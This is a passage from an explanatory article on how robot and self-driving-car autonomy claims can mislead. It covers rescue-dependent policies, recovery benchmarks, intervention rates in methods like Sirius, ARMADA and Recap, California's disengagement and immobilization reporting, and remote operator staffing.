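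Measures that cover only successful trials can mislead too. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), a robot steered instruments through a model of blood vessels. Without a clinician, it succeeded in 23% of 200 runs. Its successful runs took a median of 59.5 seconds, compared with 72.15 seconds when a clinician worked with full AI assistance. The robot was probably faster partly because it finished only the easier runs.

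Teams with little time for testing can use a sequential test, which lets them check the evidence as it comes in and stop early without raising the risk of a false conclusion. *Physical AI* describes one that needs 10 to 50 trials and saves up to 32% of them. The method in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also works with graded scores, such as the chess milestones. Sequential tests don't help if the trials influence each other, for example when a worn gripper makes a whole afternoon's attempts fail.

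### Telling dependence from incompetence

A policy may have a low unaided success rate because it depends on rescue or because it never learned the task. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training two versions of the policy that differ only in how much credit they receive for rescued attempts.

In one version, the reward at the end of a rescued attempt can raise the value of every earlier step, including the mistake before the takeover. In the other, the learning program treats the takeover as the end of a failed attempt, so the mistake gets no credit for the later success. The operator's steps stay in both data sets, so both versions can learn from the corrections. Both start from the same demonstrations and train for the same number of steps. The operator follows the same written rules for both and doesn't know which version is running. This design suits tasks in which the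 only reward comes at the end. If there were a reward or penalty at every step, ending the attempt early would change more than the credit given to the mistake.

Both versions then run without an operator from the same starting positions. The evaluator records whether each attempt succeeds and whether the robot enters the kind of state that used to trigger takeovers, such as a plug pressed against the rim of the socket.

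| Version with credit, compared with the other | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Succeeds less often and enters takeover states more often | Dependence on rescue |
| Succeeds equally rarely and enters them equally often | A hard task, too little training or missing recovery data |
| Enters them more often but succeeds equally often | It has learned to get out of trouble by itself |
| Succeeds less often but doesn't enter them more often | The credit harmed learning in some other way |

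In the earlier socket example, the version with credit would choose the hasty approach and the other version the careful one, which matches the first row. The two would succeed almost equally often with an operator present, so testing both with and without help makes the pattern easier to recognize.

The evaluator has to define a takeover state before the test. One option is to train a classifier on the takeovers from both versions, and another is to have someone mark recordings without knowing which version made them. The evaluator should count the attempts that enter such a state at least once, not the steps spent there, because a robot that jams the plug once and stays stuck for a minute would otherwise seem to seek out these states.

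The experiment needs about 90 trials per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 70% from one of 50%. Each version also needs several training runs, because policies trained under the same rules can differ by chance. Training both versions from one shared log would take less work and isolate the effect of credit. But it would miss the feedback in which a policy provokes more takeovers and then learns from them, which may be why dependence lasts.

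The experiments with simulated cars came closest to this design, but they removed a limit or penalty on takeovers rather than the credit for rescued attempts.

### Starting a test after something has gone wrong

An ordinary test starts from a tidy scene, so a policy that seldom gets into trouble can score well even if it cannot recover. *RoboRecover*, a benchmark from September 2026, starts from 2,000 situations in which an attempt has already gone off course. They come from two established simulated test suites, LIBERO and RoboTwin, each with 800 situations for training and 200 for testing.

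All the RoboTwin situations come from failed runs by four robot policies. Most LIBERO policies fail too rarely to supply enough situations, so the LIBERO set also includes runs with random disturbances during the first 150 steps and situations that people created by remote control. Three reviewers watched each recording and chose the point after which the robot no longer recovered on its own. The people who created situations then finished the task to show that recovery was possible.

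To set up a test, the simulator resets the scene and replays the recorded actions up to that point. The new policy then takes control with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps. It has no memory of the replayed actions, so even a policy that could have learned from the earlier mistake can't do so. The replay has to put the gripper and objects within 2 millimeters of their original positions.

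The benchmark also filters situations by difficulty. Four policies tried each situation five times, and a situation stayed in the set only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 trials succeeded. Removing trivial and hopeless cases makes policies easier to compare, but it also means that a score of 50% doesn't measure how often a robot would recover from the trouble it meets in practice.

On LIBERO, every policy did much worse after something had gone wrong:

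| Policy | Ordinary start | Start off course |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 52.1% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 54.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 46.8% |
| π0 | 85.2% | 37.8% |

UnifoLM had the highest ordinary score but came fourth in recovery, 16.4 percentage points behind π0.5 (95% interval 9.1 to 23.8), so the change in ranking is not due to chance. π0.5 could be the better choice for a robot that will work without an operator if trouble is common, even though it fails more often from a normal start.

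The RoboTwin results are more relevant to unattended work because they show how policies cope with their own failures:

| Policy | Ordinary start | Start off course | Start from its own failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 64.3% | 43.2% | 19.8% |
| X-VLA | 54.3% | 49.8% | 17.8% |
| SmolVLA | 42.7% | 33.0% | 17.3% |
| π0.5 | 34.5% | 32.6% | 15.2% |

The best of the other policies recovered from each policy's failures in 58% to 70% of trials. Most of these situations were therefore recoverable, but not by the policy that caused them. Part of the gap is a selection effect, because the benchmark took these situations from runs in which that policy had failed. But a robot working alone mainly faces its own failures, so the last column is a better guide to how it would cope than the overall recovery score.

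A person who took over by remote control from 50 of the LIBERO situations completed the task in 82% of them. This is a useful baseline because even a human rescuer would fail in some of these states. Starting 30 steps earlier raised π0.5's success rate from 64.4% to 74.0%, so earlier help made the problem easier.

These policies did not train under conditions that would reveal dependence on rescue, so the results don't show whether takeovers would have made their recovery better or worse. Researchers could answer that question by applying the method to the two matched versions and starting each test at a moment when the operator used to step in. Simulators can recreate those moments exactly, but on a real robot someone would have to set them up by hand.

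*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from the same month, found even lower recovery rates. It contains 2,178 situations taken from failures by six policies and sorted into four levels. These range from the first, where the robot only has to try again, to the fourth, where it has to clear away an obstruction before it can continue. On one group of tasks, π0 recovered in 56.4% of cases at the first level and 8.4% at the fourth. On the largest group, all six policies scored zero at the fourth level. Because a vision-language model sorted the situations and the benchmark had no filter like RoboRecover's, some of the hardest ones may have been close to impossible.

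Training on recoveries helped only a little. Adding 3,184 recoveries that people recorded by remote control to the training data of the OpenVLA-OFT policy raised its recovery rate on the largest group from 19.3% to 23.6%, while its ordinary success rate fell from 94.5% to 91.6%. Recovery also became less likely as the number of actions policies carried out between camera readings rose from 4 to 32. Longer sequences can keep small copying errors from growing, as Zhang and colleagues showed, but they also delay the robot's response to a failed grasp.

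## What research papers and companies report

In a laboratory, a failed attempt usually wastes a few minutes, so researchers can easily measure how often a robot succeeds without help. On a public road or in a customer's warehouse, a failure can injure someone or spoil an order, so most figures from these places cover the combined performance of the robot and its human staff.

### Sirius and ARMADA

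In 2022, Liu and colleagues designed Sirius for a robot that a person always monitors. The 100% success rate mentioned earlier is for the robot and operator working together, so the researchers also reported how often the policy succeeded alone and what share of the recorded steps the operator controlled.

On the real robot, Liu and colleagues tested five saved versions of each policy for five trials apiece, then ran the best one for 32 trials. In simulation, they averaged the three best-scoring versions, which probably slightly overstates the policy's performance. The operator's share of the steps fell from round to round, although someone still had to watch the robot the whole time. They caution that an operator with different skills or risk tolerance might have produced different results.

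*ARMADA*, from October 2025, replaces constant human watching with a program that compares the attempt so far with the demonstrations and calls a person if the difference exceeds a threshold. The robot then backs up to an earlier position, and the person restores the scene if necessary and steers from there. Over three rounds of testing, with retraining in between, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points with Sirius.

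ARMADA started from a higher rate because rewinding adds human work, so its rate had further to fall. The larger fall therefore doesn't mean that its policies ended up needing less help than those of Sirius. For example, if ARMADA's rate fell from 50% to 26.7% and that of Sirius fell from 30% to 21.2%, Sirius would need less help at the end.

The warning program also affects how often people step in. On a mug-hanging task, it caught 78% of failures and raised a false alarm in 17.5% of successful attempts. If people step in only after a warning and the policy succeeds alone 40% of the time, warnings come in 54% of attempts. Raising the policy's unaided success rate to 70% would lower that to 36%. Warnings would also drop, to 37%, if the policy stayed the same but the program caught only half of the failures.

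The success rate is better evidence, and it rose by 25.9% on average with ARMADA, more than four times the improvement with Sirius. ARMADA's developers do not say whether they counted attempts with takeovers as successes. To count false alarms, they had to know which attempts would have succeeded without help, which suggests that the success rate covers only what the policy did alone. However, they collected human corrections in the same trials, so some of the successes may have involved an operator.

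The developers also ran an experiment to increase human control. With three robots folding towels at once, they collected more than twice as much human-controlled data as with one robot in the same time. They count this as a benefit because the data improve the next policy. An intervention rate can therefore be high simply because a team is training efficiently.

### Recap's supervised and unsupervised attempts

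Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot policies, published its Recap method in November 2025. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used it to improve a vision-language-action model (VLA) at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Recap uses these predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than a set standard, except that human corrections are always labelled "better". The VLA trains on the actions with their labels. When it later controls the robot, it is given the "better" label so that it produces the kind of action that had this label in training.

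The value network learns from recorded outcomes, so rescued attempts can inflate its estimates, but Recap's mixture of data should limit this inflation. For the boxes, each of two rounds contained 600 attempts without an operator's help and 360 with takeovers. If an operator supervised the same share of attempts in the earlier socket example, the careful approach would correctly have a higher value than the hasty one, about 0.66 versus 0.43. The careful approach would not have the higher value if an operator supervised every attempt.

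The robots trained to fold T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour had risen by 50% after the second. In a stricter test, where a shirt counted only if its collar faced up, the policy reached 97%, again without corrections. Because no one intervened, the policy could not have learned to rely on rescue during these rounds.

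The final tests were probably run without operator help as well. Each attempt had a time limit, and most failed attempts at box assembly ran out of time, which an operator could often have prevented. But Amin and colleagues do not state a rule against takeovers. They do report that people judged the outcomes and reset the scenes.

They also report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs show endurance, but to calculate an unaided success rate, a reader would also need to know how many drinks failed and how often someone had to tidy up.

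### A late start and a spoken hint

Two successors from 2026 use human help that an intervention rate would not capture. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) left a large VLA unchanged and trained a small network to refine its actions during the hardest few seconds of a task, such as fitting a screwdriver onto a tiny screw. During training, a person decided when to hand control from the VLA to the small network, could take over, and marked each attempt as a success or failure. The program stored the executed actions and estimated the next step's value with the policy's own action. This combination should lead to a policy that works alone.

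Most of the tests began just before the difficult part. In the zip-tie task, for example, the robot already held both ends of the tie. Each method had 50 trials per task from these starting points. Xu and colleagues also tested the two hardest tasks from the robot's home position and found lower success rates, because errors in the earlier steps carried over. If a robot reaches the difficult part properly in 70% of attempts and succeeds in 90% of those, it completes the whole task only 63% of the time, so reporting the 90% alone would overstate its success.

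Xu and colleagues describe an option in which the VLA also learns to predict when the operator would switch networks, so the system can switch without a person. They don't make clear which tests used it. On one task, the new policy overtook the alternatives after 5 minutes of practice data, but the experiment had taken about 40 minutes in all.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on many kinds of data, including failed attempts from earlier tests and human takeovers. People marked the stretches in which the robot made a mistake and scored each attempt from 1 to 5, so a mistake has its own label even when a rescue makes the attempt succeed. The robot is then prompted for a score of 5 and no mistakes. The model matched the separate Recap models on their own tasks, and did worse on all of those tasks when it was trained without the data from earlier tests.

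A person can also coach this model in words. The robot followed an onlooker's step-by-step instructions to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained to do. The operator never takes control during such an attempt, so the intervention rate is zero, even though the robot may be unable to do the task without the coach. Ai and colleagues can later train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot works alone only after that.

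### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to file yearly counts of takeovers, known as disengagement reports. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (February 20, 2026) covers December 2024 through November 2025. It warns that the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

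The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro, which planned a robotaxi service with Uber, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. That is about three times as many takeovers per mile. Nuro's software may have become worse, but the company may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to step in sooner. The two averages aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

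The count also gave companies an incentive to improve their figure by driving on easy roads, or by having their drivers wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous.

A bigger gap was that companies had to report only on testing. Cars running under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers, were exempt. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have extended the reports to those cars. Instead, the April 2026 rules ended the reports.

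California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the events companies must now report under each type of permit. Companies testing with a driver aboard must file monthly reports of hard braking and of system failures that made the driver take over. Companies testing without a driver must report hard braking and immobilizations. Paid driverless services must report immobilizations every quarter. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

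An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that lasts until someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. It is the closest equivalent on the road to a human reset. Companies must report how long the car stood there, what they tried before a person moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These reports are more useful for judging unattended driving than records of test drivers taking the wheel, because they record what happened when nobody was there to take over.

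### Robotaxis with nobody aboard

California has allowed tests of self-driving cars without a person inside since April 2018. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 36 companies have permission to test with a driver and six without one. Waymo, the main commercial operator, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024* (2026), Californians took more than 1.2 million commercial rides in self-driving cars in December 2025, up from fewer than 200,000 in May 2024.

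These cars do not depend on a person who can grab the wheel within a second, but it is harder to judge whether they depend on slower help. The new rules distinguish between a remote driver, who steers or brakes the car in real time, and a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't handle. If an assistant's advice gets a stopped car moving again, that is neither an immobilization nor a takeover by a test driver, and none of the required reports include it. The public figures therefore do not show how often the cars need advice.

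A blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 left many Waymo cars in difficulty at once. With traffic signals out, the cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, though that count doesn't show how many of the stopped cars were waiting for a remote assistant. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo has since updated the software for dark signals.

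Remote staff are busiest when all the robots run into the same problem at once. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of advice every two hours, eight or nine assistants are busy on average. If a blackout makes every car ask for that minute of advice within the same ten minutes, answering them all in that time takes 100 assistants. A fleet that seems almost independent on ordinary days can therefore still need a large staff for emergencies like this. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, but the rule doesn't limit how long cars wait for advice.

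### Remote staff for laundry and packing robots

Two companies that use Physical Intelligence's models are open about their remote operators. Both describe their results in an article published on February 24, 2026 (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Weave, which builds home robots, has them fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when a fold isn't presentable. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and a remote team corrects mistakes. These accounts are partly advertising, but they include figures.

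Ultra's robot packed orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If Ultra measures autonomy as a share of total time, as Weave does, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. At an assumed rate of 150 items an hour, the robot would have packed 1,200 items. If each takeover lasted 20 seconds, there were 52 takeovers, and at most 4% of the items needed one. If each lasted 5 seconds, there were 207, and up to 17% of the items needed one. The robot's unaided success rate could therefore have been 96% or 83% at the same reported autonomy, even if every takeover was necessary and the robot packed all the remaining items correctly.

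Weave also reports takeovers per load of laundry, which is more informative. Adding Weave's own data to the model's early training halved takeovers and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. The drop in missed grasps makes it more believable that the policy improved, because that measure doesn't depend on when staff chose to step in.

Neither company gives a success rate for a shift without the remote team's help. Both also use data from service to improve their models, as Sirius did, so the training data come from robots that had help. More figures of this kind are likely, since Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its latest models to outside developers on October 13, 2026. Videos need the same care, because a clip of a humanoid doing housework could show a policy working alone, a person steering every movement from another room, or anything in between.

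### When an assisted figure is the right one

A warehouse that rents a packing robot along with its remote team has little reason to ask how the robot would do alone, because it needs to know how many orders leave correctly packed and what the service costs. The assisted success rate measures the first, and the operators' time helps in estimating the second. By the fan-out formula, if each robot needs an operator 3.6% of the time, one person could handle almost 28 robots, though the number is far lower in practice.

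A success rate that includes operator help applies only to the staffing level at which it was measured. If a company measures the rate with one operator for every two robots and later assigns one operator to every twenty, the published rate no longer describes the service. The company should therefore report how many robots each operator supervises and how long the robots wait for help.

Safety is the other good reason for not having an unaided figure, since removing the driver from an untested car could cause crashes. California now requires 50,000 test miles with a driver before an ordinary car may drive without one, and 500,000 for a heavy truck. During that stage, a company can use the lower limit and the simulations described earlier. Safety doesn't justify leaving out the figure for a robot arm that folds shirts, because an unattended test would do little harm.

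Commercial pressure can also affect which facts reach the public. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had struck her. California revoked Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. The case did not involve takeovers, but it is a reason to ask for the full log of a trial and not only a clip or a percentage.

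### Questions for any claim of autonomy

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| How often did the robot succeed with help and without it, and in how many trials? | With its operator, Sirius always succeeded, however good or bad the policy was |
| Who or what could step in, and how? | A person can coach π0.7 through a task without touching the controls |
| How many takeovers were there, and how long did they last? | 96.4% autonomy could mean 52 takeovers in a shift or 207 |
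| Who reset the scene or fetched the robot, and how often? | A robotaxi stuck in a traffic lane may need a person to drive it away |
| Where did each trial begin and end? | RL Token scored higher when trials began just before the hard part |
| Which attempts or miles does the figure leave out? | California's disengagement reports did not cover paid robotaxi rides |
| How many robots did each person supervise? | Help that arrives quickly on a normal day may be slow in a blackout |
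| If nobody tested the robot alone, why not? | Danger is a good reason on a road and a weak one at a folding table |
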